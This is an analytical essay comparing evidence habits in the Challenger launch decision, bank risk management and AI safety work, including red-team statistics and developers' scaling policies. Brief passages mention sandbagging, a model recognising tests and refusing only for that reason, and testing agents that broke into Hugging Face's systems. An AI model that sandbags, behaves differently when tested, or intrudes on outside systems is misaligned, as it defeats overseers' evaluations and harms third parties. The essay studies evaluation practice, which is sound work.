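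The argument took place in two telephone conferences with NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters. In the second, the engineer Roger Boisjoly went through the damage on earlier flights and the results of laboratory tests. In an account published by the Online Ethics Center, Boisjoly recalls that NASA asked him several times to quantify his concerns. He replied that he couldn't, because he had already presented all his data.

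Those data were ambiguous. The worst leak of hot gas past a seal had happened on the coldest flight, but the next worst was on one of the warmest. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, conceded this in testimony to the Presidential Commission. He also said that some of the data were going the wrong way and that the launch would be far outside Thiokol's experience. NASA would not accept the 53-degree limit and asked the company to look at the data again. Thiokol's managers conferred privately, overruled their engineers and recommended the launch.

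A better comparison was possible. The engineers had looked for a pattern among the flights with damaged O-rings and left out the undamaged ones. When the Commission put all 24 flights together, it found damage on all four launched with the joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the twenty launched at 66°F or warmer. Suppose temperature made no difference and the seven damaged flights fell at random among the 24. The chance that the four coldest would all be among the seven is:

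(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300. The calculation overstates the evidence a little, because the dividing line was chosen after looking at the results. Still, it could have given Boisjoly the kind of number NASA was asking for. The engineers had only a few hours to prepare, and they were arguing about a temperature at which nobody had flown.

A missing number was only one reason the concern failed to get through. After the first conference, one Marshall manager thought Thiokol wanted a delay. Another, Stanley Reinartz, thought the company was only raising questions, and he decided not to tell the more senior officials who would approve the launch. Those officials also did not know that NASA had placed a formal constraint on launches because of O-ring damage, or that the booster project manager had waived it six times in a row. The Commission thought it highly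 unlikely that the officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

### Feynman and the two estimates

NASA's managers demanded more proof from Boisjoly than from themselves. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a flight. Working engineers put it at about 1 in 100, and managers at about 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

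Louis Ullian, the safety officer for the launch range, had taken the simpler approach of counting past failures. Of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. New designs fail more often in their early flights, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fair rate for a mature rocket, and that special care might bring it below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two boosters, so its risk of a booster failure was twice the rate for a single rocket.

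NASA officials answered that crewed flight had a different philosophy and relied on "engineering judgment" instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman then asked why, if judgement was the method, the managers' judgement differed so much from the engineers'. The estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely:

| Who made the estimate | Chance of engine failure |
|---|---|
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
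| Engineers at the manufacturer, Rocketdyne | 1 in 10,000 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| An independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Managers also pointed to the shuttle's record of safe flights. At the engineers' estimate of a 1% chance of loss per flight, the shuttle had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely (0.99^24). The record before Challenger was therefore almost as likely under the engineers' estimate as under the managers', so nobody could tell from it which estimate was right.

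Feynman also criticised NASA's use of numbers. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded an O-ring a third of the way through its radius. In a test, a ring had failed only when cut as deep as a full radius, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman compared this to a new bridge with a crack a third of the way through a beam. The engineers had designed the beam not to crack at all, so the crack meant the design had failed, and the uncracked part was not a margin of safety.

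NASA also modeled the erosion mathematically by fitting a curve to data on a similar material. Some measurements were twice what the curve predicted and some were half. Feynman had little objection to making such a model, but he did object to believing its answer.

NASA therefore had the faults of both cultures. It trusted a rough formula that supported flying and set aside probabilities that did not. Engineers who wanted to stop a launch had to supply numbers, while managers who wanted to go ahead could rely on judgement and past success. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, later testified that his side had found itself trying to prove that the boosters would not work, whereas a contractor normally had to show that they would.

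### Vaughan's explanation and its critics

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which draws on NASA's archives and on interviews, the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that NASA's managers had mostly followed the rules and had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She thought the case was disturbing because they had followed the rules. Over several years engineers and managers had found unexpected damage to the O-rings, analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flown again. Each acceptance became part of the standard for judging the next. Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people get used to a departure from what they originally expected until they no longer see it as one.

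In Vaughan's account, everyone involved on the night before the Challenger launch shared an engineering culture that respected measurements and distrusted hunches. Boisjoly's worry came from experience, so it looked weak by the standards he and his colleagues normally applied to each other.

Boisjoly's testimony to the Presidential Commission fits this. Before he fought hard against the Challenger launch, he had helped to justify earlier launches by accepting some O-ring damage, because bench tests showed that the rings kept contact in the first fraction of a second after ignition. This was his "comfort basis" for flying in normal conditions, by which he meant conditions covered by the existing data.

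Feynman found the same drift in the main engines, which shows that a standard can slip despite precise numbers if people can redefine what the numbers measure. Under NASA's original rule, a part could fly for a given time only if two samples had run twice as long without failing. When turbine blades began to crack, the earliest after the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds. It defended this limit as cautious by citing one turbine that had run for 3,800 seconds undamaged, although two others that ran at least that long had 17 cracked blades between them. Later it argued that a crack was not a failure unless the blade broke.

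Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied accidents in complex technologies, thought that Vaughan made too much of culture and too little of power. In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, he blamed the launch on managers who, under pressure to keep to a schedule, overrode the people who knew most about the danger. The Commission had also blamed pressure, concluding that Thiokol's managers changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. The Online Ethics Center's guide to the people involved says that Lund, whom the engineers had convinced of the danger, reversed himself under pressure from NASA and his own management. During the private discussion, another manager told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.

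Vaughan and Perrow partly explain different things. Customer pressure is a good explanation for why Thiokol changed its advice within a few hours, but a weaker one for why engineers had accepted O-ring damage for years, when most of them did not foresee a disaster and nobody had to overrule them.

### Were incentives the real cause?

Perrow's objection applies to the banks too. If people believe numbers only when the numbers help them, then "calculative culture" may just be another name for self-interest.

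People with a real conviction about numbers should apply it whichever way the result points, while people following an incentive will change their standards when the evidence is inconvenient. JPMorgan's investment office and NASA's management both fail this test badly. Bank D's risk officer himself pointed to incentives when he described how the bank paid its local managers. In these three cases, incentives and power explain more than culture does.

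Incentives explain less at Goethebank. Its operational risk director refused to calculate a figure he thought would be wrong, although regulators were encouraging banks to do so and a larger measurement programme would probably have brought him more staff. The head of the market-risk team kept doubting a new number that had pleased the traders. But managers who waited for the accounts in 2002 also put off an unpleasant decision, and the strategy department had territory to protect.

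The long dispute at Fraser Bank over how to divide economic capital best illustrates how incentives and culture combine. The fastest-growing unit objected to its share and had enough power to defeat the central team, as an incentive explanation predicts. But the bank's culture determined what counted as an argument, so the unit attacked the method, and the settlement was another method. Power also decided who won at Goethebank, but the culture there let people who disliked economic capital simply say that they did not need it.

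These cases can't separate the effects of incentives from those of culture, because in none of them did one change while the other stayed the same. The distinction still matters for preventing failures. Better measurement would have helped Boisjoly but done little for JPMorgan, where staff already had a measure that pointed to a huge loss. Its trading office needed someone who could stop the trading and whose pay and career did not depend on it.

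The early signs below are inferences from these cases, and nobody has tested whether they predict failure elsewhere.

| How the decision fails | Where it happened | Early sign |
|---|---|---|
| A danger outside the model belongs to nobody | Banks A and B | Staff can list what the model leaves out but cannot name who is responsible for it |
| People choose the more convenient number | JPMorgan | A new method lowers the risk just as a limit starts to bind |
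| A warning waits for proof | Goethebank | A trusted indicator gets worse and nobody has agreed what level calls for action |
| Standards slip one exception at a time | Bank D, NASA | The same waiver comes up again, and the main argument for it is that nothing went wrong last time |
| A concern loses because it has no number | Challenger | People who want to stop must prove danger, and people who want to go ahead need not prove safety |

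## Where do AI safety teams get their habits of evidence?

Roger Boisjoly and his colleagues shared standards that treated a worry without a number as weak evidence. An AI safety team may have no shared standards. Its members can come from machine learning, computer security, forecasting, safety engineering or biology, and people in each field learn to trust some kinds of evidence and discount others. These habits are fairly clear from the fields' writings, but it is less certain how well people keep them inside a company, because on-site studies are lacking.

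An imaginary test result shows the differences. Testers ask a new model 10,000 times, in many wordings, for help with a dangerous step in growing a virus. The model refuses 9,999 times and once gives an answer that the graders mark as harmful.

### Machine learning: scores on shared tests

Before shared tests became common, language technology researchers showed their programs in small demonstrations, and colleagues judged them by eye. One veteran recalled in *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023) that the performance measure was "Oh my God it does that?" DARPA, which funds research for the US military, had trouble telling whether the work it paid for was making progress.

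Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, describe DARPA's Common Task Framework of the late 1980s. Everyone works on the same narrow problem with the same public data, and a fixed formula scores each program on examples its developers have not seen. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) credits Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA with much of the framework's early development. Today, researchers usually justify a new method by beating the best score on a shared test.

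According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, such a score only supports a conclusion about how well a model will do on average on new examples from the same source. That conclusion is sound if the test data played no part in building the model, the examples were drawn independently, and there are enough of them, though weaker versions of these conditions can sometimes suffice. Any claim about a broader ability needs a further argument. Relying on these scores means discounting whatever nobody has scored. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports Koch and Peterson's complaint that it also narrows research, because the safest way to publish is to make small improvements to methods that already score well.

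Someone with this training would record the imaginary result as a failure rate of 0.01% and ask how the previous model did. The rate is useful for comparing two models on the same prompts. But the testers chose their wordings to provoke a failure, so the 10,000 attempts are not a random sample of what users ask, and the rate depends on the testers as well as the model.

### Computer security: one working attack

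In computer security, a single working attack proves that a weakness exists, but a failed search for one proves little. Herley (2016) explains in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no observation can show a system is secure, because a successful attack may come tomorrow. Herley had used a six-character, lower-case password at a large online shop for fifteen years without trouble, but this neither proves the password safe nor refutes the claim that it will fail one day.

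AI red teams adopted much of this outlook. Microsoft's AI Red Team grew out of the company's existing red-teaming work in 2018 and had tested more than 100 products by October 2024. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, insist that this work is not safety benchmarking. A red team looks for new harms as well as the known ones that a benchmark measures.

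A tester from this field would first try to reproduce the one harmful answer, in case it was a grading mistake. If the answer is confirmed, the 9,999 refusals offer little reassurance, because an attacker can use a script to make repeated attempts. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of working, about 6,900 attempts give an even chance of at least one success.

The drawback of this outlook, which Herley also points out, is that defences pile up. A new attack can always justify adding one, but no observation can show that an existing one is unnecessary. After the one harmful answer, a team could easily add a filter that also blocks honest biology students, and would then struggle to find evidence for removing it.

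The asymmetry also has limits that one can calculate. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares two hypotheses, that a model gives harmful answers at some rate p, or at a lower rate, for example half of p. The likelihood ratio is the probability of a result under the higher rate divided by its probability under the lower one. For n independent attempts it is:

no harmful answers: ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^n

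one harmful answer: 2 × ((1 − p) / (1 − p/2))^(n − 1)

A ratio of 1 is no evidence either way. Ratios below 1 favour the lower rate, and ratios above 1 favour the higher. With 10,000 attempts the formulas give:

| Rates compared | Ratio after no harmful answers | Ratio after one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 against 1 in 2,000 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 1 in 10,000 against 1 in 20,000 | 0.61 | 1.21 |
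| 1 in 100,000 against 1 in 200,000 | 0.95 | 1.90 |

In this example, a team runs 10,000 tests, gets one harmful answer, and compares the rate of harmful answers it fears with half that rate. If the team fears a rate of 1 in 1,000, the result is good news, because testers should have seen about ten harmful answers at that rate. Seeing only one favours the lower rate by 74 to 1. If the team fears a rate of 1 in 100,000, one harmful answer nearly doubles the odds that the feared rate is the true one, while a clean result would have lowered them by only 5%. The two results are equally informative when the feared rate is about 1 in 14,000. The security habit of giving one failure more weight than a clean result therefore suits harms rarer than that, but misleads teams about more common ones.

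A clean result is also stronger evidence of safety when the testers are good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's made-up example, a red team breaks an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails once, the odds shift ninefold towards safety, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts when the failure rates being compared are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000. A team that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often provides no evidence by failing, even if its success rate is high. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. A model that recognised the test might refuse every time for that reason, which would make the number of refusals much weaker evidence.

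### Forecasting: personal probabilities

Forecasters state how likely they think something is and are then scored against what happens. In a comment on *Is AI forecasting a waste of effort on the margin*, a forum post, one forecaster describes probabilities as "a tool that I use to cull inaccurate models" of the world. Forecasters demonstrate skill through a record in which, for example, things they gave a 20% chance happen about a fifth of the time. They discount confident arguments that don't include a number.

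A forecaster would use the harmful answer to revise an earlier estimate. Suppose testers reproduce the answer, and their procedure would produce such a finding by mistake 5% of the time. On Kaur's simplest formula, the finding is 20 times as likely from a model that has the dangerous ability as from one that lacks it. Someone who had put the chance of that ability at 20% should raise it to 83%, and someone who had started at 2% should raise it to 29%. Their estimates still differ widely, although both people have reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

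More evidence would bring them together, as would a record of past forecasts showing whose starting points to trust, but no such record exists for catastrophes. Even people in AI safety disagree about how much these figures add. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 experts when the first human-level AI would arrive and how likely an existential catastrophe was. One of them, Daniel Filan, was willing to estimate the date but warned that "you're not gonna get tons more info from the numbers".

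### Safety engineering: a structured argument

Safety engineers want to know which claim a piece of evidence supports, and how. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models* describes an assurance case as a claim about a system, broken into smaller claims, with an argument linking each one to evidence. Good test results count for little without such an argument, and a good average also counts for little. By the same reasoning, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* treats a 99.9% benchmark score as less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed.

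The one harmful answer shows that the model sometimes gives this kind of help, but the safeguards together may still keep it from users. A separate filter that misses one harmful answer in 100 would cut the combined rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million, but only if the filter's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A strange wording that gets past the model may also get past the filter, so an engineer would ask for evidence that the mistakes are unrelated before accepting the smaller figure. NASA's "safety factor of three" was an argument of this kind, and one of its steps was wrong.

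Commercial aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* cites this figure only as an analogy, because AI has no comparable accident statistics. The paper borrows aviation's principle that standards of evidence should be stricter when a failure would be more severe and harder to reverse.

People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) contrasts Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will need to show that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Wasil, who want developers to show that it is safe. Thiokol's engineers faced the first kind of burden on the night before the Challenger launch, when they were asked to show that launching was unsafe.

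### Biosecurity: knowing how to do it

Much of laboratory biology depends on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. A biosecurity specialist would start by reading the answer graded as harmful to check whether it is correct and would get a beginner past a point where beginners usually fail. If it contains a mistake that would ruin the experiment, the graders may have counted an answer that would have helped nobody.

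For the same reason, specialists discount test scores that show only what a model can explain. Trials with people give them some support. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares studies from 2023 to 2026. In one conducted entirely on computers, 57 novices were about four times as accurate with a model's help. In the laboratory, an Anthropic trial with eight people found no evidence of uplift. In another, with five people in each group, those with AI tended to do better, but the trial was too small to be conclusive. Trials this small could have missed a large effect, and both date from 2025, so they used much weaker models than today's.

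After trying out its procedure on volunteers, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) recommends replacing formal hypothesis tests in uplift studies with detailed descriptions of how the AI changes what people do. Someone trained in machine learning would ask for a bigger sample instead. A developer could use these descriptions to see which step a model makes easier, but it is hard to base a yes-or-no rule on them.

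Specialists also have to decide how skilled participants in safety trials should be with AI. Many of the people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for these evaluations, said that participants often use the model less than researchers expect. Most thought that participants should be trained in AI tools or already know them. Otherwise, their unfamiliarity with chatbots may make the model look safer than it is.

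### The community around the teams

These five readings of the harmful answer can all be correct. A team has to decide which matters most, and its choice depends partly on who its members are and what they read. Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied a community whose members work across the tech industry, universities and policy organisations. They argue that several overlapping groups have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its founding ideas come from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good; longtermism, which gives great moral weight to the far future; and the study of threats to humanity's survival.

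Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, lists the study's four core sites in its notice of a talk by Ahmed: online community-building through forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. The study describes the community's growth and its research as reinforcing each other. It gives the hypothetical example of a student who joins a discussion group, reads the forums, takes a job building language models and spends evenings on safety papers from the same forums. A company could acquire a habit of evidence in this way without anyone there choosing it.

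Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left out most discussion of parallel communities such as AI ethics. They treat forecasting as a separate site, but not computer security or biosecurity. The study is therefore good evidence about one source of safety teams' habits, but weaker evidence about the mix of habits within a team.

Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*, a later commentary, takes up the study's account of the community and traces the fear of machines escaping human control to a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, a separate critique of the field's habits, compares the norms of mainstream AI research with what alignment needs and proposes a code of eight principles, including independent verification. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external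 red-team study of its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some depth. One person coded all ten papers, so the exact proportions mean little.

McLean's interviews, which predate the study, suggest that the community is less uniform than the phrase "one community" implies. Seven of the 17 experts accepted to some degree the standard story of a takeover by a misaligned AI, and two explicitly rejected it. Some also criticised the movement for being insular and relying too much on theory. McLean sought a range of opinions, so the sample probably overstates how divided the field is. But everyone in it took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, which would tend to make it understate the division.

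### Disagreement among researchers and red-teamers

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest recent evidence, from a survey of 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviews with 17. Respondents rated how useful it is to study people, compared with methods such as automated benchmarks, for four risks. Researchers who study AI's social side favoured studying people by 0.74 points when a risk was severe and current. Technical researchers' preference was 0.32 points smaller, and both groups' preference fell by 0.33 points for future risks. That leaves technical researchers with a preference of 0.09 points, or practically none, for a severe future risk such as human extinction. Frontier safety teams spend much of their time on this kind of risk.

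Researchers' beliefs about evidence explain only part of these habits. One technical researcher suspected that qualitative evidence is "easier to manipulate" than numbers. But an interviewee also said a typical computational paper costs under $1,000, while another had needed $300,000 for a single study with people and lost the grant. Even a researcher who doubts benchmarks may run one when the schedule is tight. As with the banks, an outsider who sees only the finished work can't easily tell whether researchers chose a method because they trusted it or because of their circumstances.

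Red-teamers also differ among themselves. Of the 22 people interviewed for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, 20 saw the work as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts. They judged it by how many attacks succeeded and how much of the space they had covered. The other two, who came from language research, treated it as sorting outputs into harmful and harmless, and checked the results against labels. The searchers would try variations on the one harmful answer, while the other two would check whether the graders had labelled it correctly.

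Neither study provides much direct evidence about release decisions. About 70% of respondents to Bo and colleagues' survey worked in universities, and only one of their 17 interviewees worked in industry. The red-teaming study included three people from industry, and most of the others were doctoral students.

### Why a whole company should not get one label

Mikes's two types, enthusiasts and sceptics about numbers, describe how people use measurements. People in one organisation can use measurements differently, so neither type neatly describes a whole AI company. Bank C's chief risk officer, for example, insisted on measuring some risks and refused to quantify another. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic applied preset numerical rules to experts' ratings in biology and polled its own staff about AI research.

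An attack that one specialist finds by intuition during red-teaming may become a benchmark item a few months later. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) quotes Anthropic's description of red-teaming as a "qualitative approach" that can lead to automated, quantitative tests. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) lists both multiple-choice tests and uplift trials as ways to check for dangerous abilities, and acknowledges that the thresholds for those abilities can be fairly abstract.

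Labels don't describe individual researchers any better. In the survey by Bo and colleagues, 77 of the 93 researchers identified with more than one research area. The interviewee who complained most sharply about an "obsession with a single metric" was a technical researcher in industry.

A label is less likely to mislead when it describes how one team handles one risk. If one answer in 10,000 were harmful, the same team might reasonably record a 0.01% failure rate if the subject were insults but delay a release if it were a virus.

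## How much weight do the developers' own rules give to scores?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers publish policies that tie certain findings about a model to certain safeguards, so a safety team that finds one harmful answer in 10,000 doesn't have to work out its response from scratch. These policies give scores a limited role. A score can prompt a closer look, but people then have to judge whether the model has met a capability threshold, and executives decide what to do next.

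### Who assesses, who objects and who decides

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it would revise the framework, but a news search in December found no replacement.

Both companies define most thresholds by what a model could do or help someone do. OpenAI has two levels for each kind of risk, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches "High" if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI must then have safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if, for example, it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards during development as well. Neither definition mentions a test score, so someone has to judge whether a model's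 scores show that it has reached the threshold.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What starts an assessment | A Risk Report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when a model is much more capable than earlier ones | Tests during development and before release |
| What a score does by itself | Nothing automatic | Indicates that the model may have reached a threshold |
| Who writes the assessment | In-house subject experts | In-house staff |
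| Who can object | Colleagues who comment on the draft, and usually some trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders that recommends safeguards |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company's leadership, with oversight from a board committee |

If Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the claim that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway, the Risk Report also needs approval from the company's board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees.

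Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as it stood in 2025, gave scores a more definite role. The company set an alert threshold on its early-warning tests, low enough that a model should reach it before becoming dangerous. Reaching the threshold automatically required staff to assess how close the model was to the dangerous level and plan a response, but people still judged whether the model had reached that level.

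At OpenAI, measurement has its greatest influence before anyone runs a test. The company tracks a risk closely only if it meets five criteria, including that tests can measure it. It puts risks that fall short into a research category with looser duties. Fraser Bank's risk officers treated strategic and legal risks in much the same way. OpenAI's research category includes sandbagging, in which a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. If a model might be sandbagging, testers must still either find a method that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper limit for the model's true score.

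### How Anthropic moved from tests to arguments

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, relied on tests that the company had specified in advance. Anthropic had to repeat them every three months and maintain a sixfold buffer to keep a model from crossing a threshold before the next round. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

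In October 2024 Anthropic dropped the specified tests and instead required staff to make a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold, using whatever evidence they thought best. The company explained that tests chosen in advance could miss new risks or be too strict, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one. It also dropped the sixfold buffer because nobody could confidently predict how large the margin should be.

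Scores already had no automatic effect when Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Until then, a model that crossed a threshold needed a defined group of safeguards, called the next AI Safety Level. Version 3.0 kept the thresholds but stopped listing the safeguards that future models would need. Under it, a developer should instead make a "strong argument" that its models will not significantly raise the chance of catastrophe.

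Anthropic also changed its commitments by separating its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The demand for a strong argument is one of the recommendations, which the company hopes to follow but will not commit to following alone. It does promise to delay in a few situations, for instance if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one.

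### What the change gained and lost

The case for relying less on tests is that they stopped giving clear answers. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes did not show that the risk was high either. A large laboratory trial it supported was also inconclusive. A rule that treated every model that passed as dangerous would have been simple to apply but often wrong.

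This is a good reason to stop letting a test decide, but it doesn't explain why a company should promise less. Anthropic's separate argument for promising less is that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Someone could accept everything Anthropic says about tests and still think it should have kept the promise to pause.

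The main objection is that outsiders can now check less. In October 2024, Anthropic (2026) reviewed its first year under the policy and admitted several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left basic elicitation methods out of some tests, and run one set that could not establish the sixfold buffer. The company considered the risk from these lapses minimal, but it could identify them only because the rules were exact. It is harder to tell whether an argument is strong enough. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

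Outsiders can still see whether a Risk Report appears on time and whether Anthropic discloses its redactions. The company also promises a yearly outside review of its procedures, though this will not cover whether its decisions were right. A published argument gives critics more to examine than a bare score, since they can challenge each step. The larger loss is that outsiders can no longer tell, before the results come in, which result would stop a release.

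Anthropic has moved towards the habits of Mikes's sceptics, who argue about a result after they have it. Who takes part in the argument therefore matters more, but the policy has become vaguer about this. Version 3.0 called for "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report. By version 3.4, Anthropic promised only to ask for internal feedback. The change log mentions a revision to internal feedback in April and describes that month's changes as mostly clarifications. Other checks grew stronger over the same months, because the Long-Term Benefit Trust gained the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

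### How the burden of proof changes the weight of a score

The same score can decide a case or count for nothing, depending on who has to prove what. Suppose a team thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model could help a novice make a weapon. It runs an easy test that every dangerous model passes, but so do 60% of harmless ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous becomes:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.60) ≈ 0.29

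If the model fails, the chance drops to zero.

Two companies can read the same test score correctly and still act differently because their rules differ. Suppose one requires evidence of safety and adds safeguards unless the chance of danger is below 5%. The other requires evidence of danger and adds safeguards only if the chance is above 50%. The test determines whether the first company adds safeguards, since only a fail brings the chance below 5%. It makes no difference to the second, because neither result brings the chance close to 50%.

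The numbers are invented, but they also illustrate why elicitation matters so much for a rule-out. Suppose the testers are less thorough, and one dangerous model in ten fails the test. After a fail, the chance of danger is now:

(0.20 × 0.10) / (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.40) ≈ 0.06

That is just above the first company's limit, so the same failing score no longer clears the model. The difference would not change the second company's decision.

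Saturation is a problem for the cautious company too. Once every harmless model also passes, a pass leaves the estimate at its original 20%. The company still adds safeguards, but that decision depends entirely on what people believed before the test. A rule like this is sustainable only while it is practical to apply the safeguards to nearly every new model.

Real policies don't contain limits like 5% or 50%. Stelling and colleagues gave all twelve developers less than 25% of the available marks for stating a risk tolerance, the most risk a developer will accept. Without such a limit, people have to decide case by case what counts as ruling something out. The executives who want to release a model also judge whether the argument for its safety is strong enough.

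### Claude Opus 4: safeguards without a finding

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, including filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model. Anthropic applied them because it could no longer clearly rule out that its model had crossed the threshold that called for them, as it had for earlier models. It had not determined that Opus 4 had actually crossed it.

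This put the burden of proof on showing that the model was safe, so an uncertain result was enough to trigger stronger protection. If Anthropic had required proof of danger instead, the same evidence would not have triggered it, and the company might have waited years for that proof. The company later said that it could apply the safeguards at a reasonable cost. Adding them unnecessarily would therefore have done modest harm, mainly some extra expense and some blocked questions from honest scientists.

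Acting on doubt had another drawback. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act, but it had none to show them. It wrote that its internal uncertainty made for "a weak external case". Evidence that is strong enough for a company to act on to protect itself may be too weak to justify a rule for everyone else.

Anthropic also made the standard easier to meet shortly beforehand. On 14 May it excluded sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal the model, from the attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. Until then it had excluded only insiders working for a state. Anthropic reasoned that the main danger in biology came from large numbers of users getting around the filters, and that few employees could steal the model. That may well be right, but loosening a requirement just before having to meet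 it resembles JPMorgan's switch to a new risk model. Outsiders can see when Anthropic made the change because it keeps a public log. Stelling and colleagues found that some other policies had weakened without a clear justification.

### Astra: a slower release

OpenAI faced a similar doubt in August 2026, with more at stake. Its framework rates a model's cybersecurity ability as Critical if the model can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out this level for its coming model, Astra, based on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments.

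OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools, and it planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. On 1 September, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It announced the release two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026), less than four weeks after the first warning. It initially limited the most advanced security abilities to a small group of testers.

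The evidence behind the September finding shows the uses and limits of a score. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

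OpenAI defines the ability in terms of unknown flaws, so even a perfect score on known flaws could not establish it. The experts' tests matched the threshold's wording much more closely. The scores still gave OpenAI a reason to slow down before it had the better evidence.

Whether OpenAI followed its own rule depends on how the rule is read. The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required the slowdown. But OpenAI slowed and restricted development without stopping all of it. On a literal reading, it did more than it had to, because in early August it had not yet found that Astra was Critical. On a stricter reading, a company that cannot rule out a danger should act as if the danger exists,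 so OpenAI should have stopped all development until the standard was ready.

The announcements don't settle this, because they describe many new controls but don't set out a general Critical standard that an outsider could compare those controls with. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, had already criticised OpenAI for not working out how to respond to Critical abilities.

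Doubt about Astra was only one reason for the delay. Agents running a security test for OpenAI had earlier broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not among them, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the incident and the early test results as reasons for slowing down. It estimates that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the delay the test results would have caused without the incident.

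### How the policies score

To measure what the policies commit developers to do, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve policies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They published supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores.

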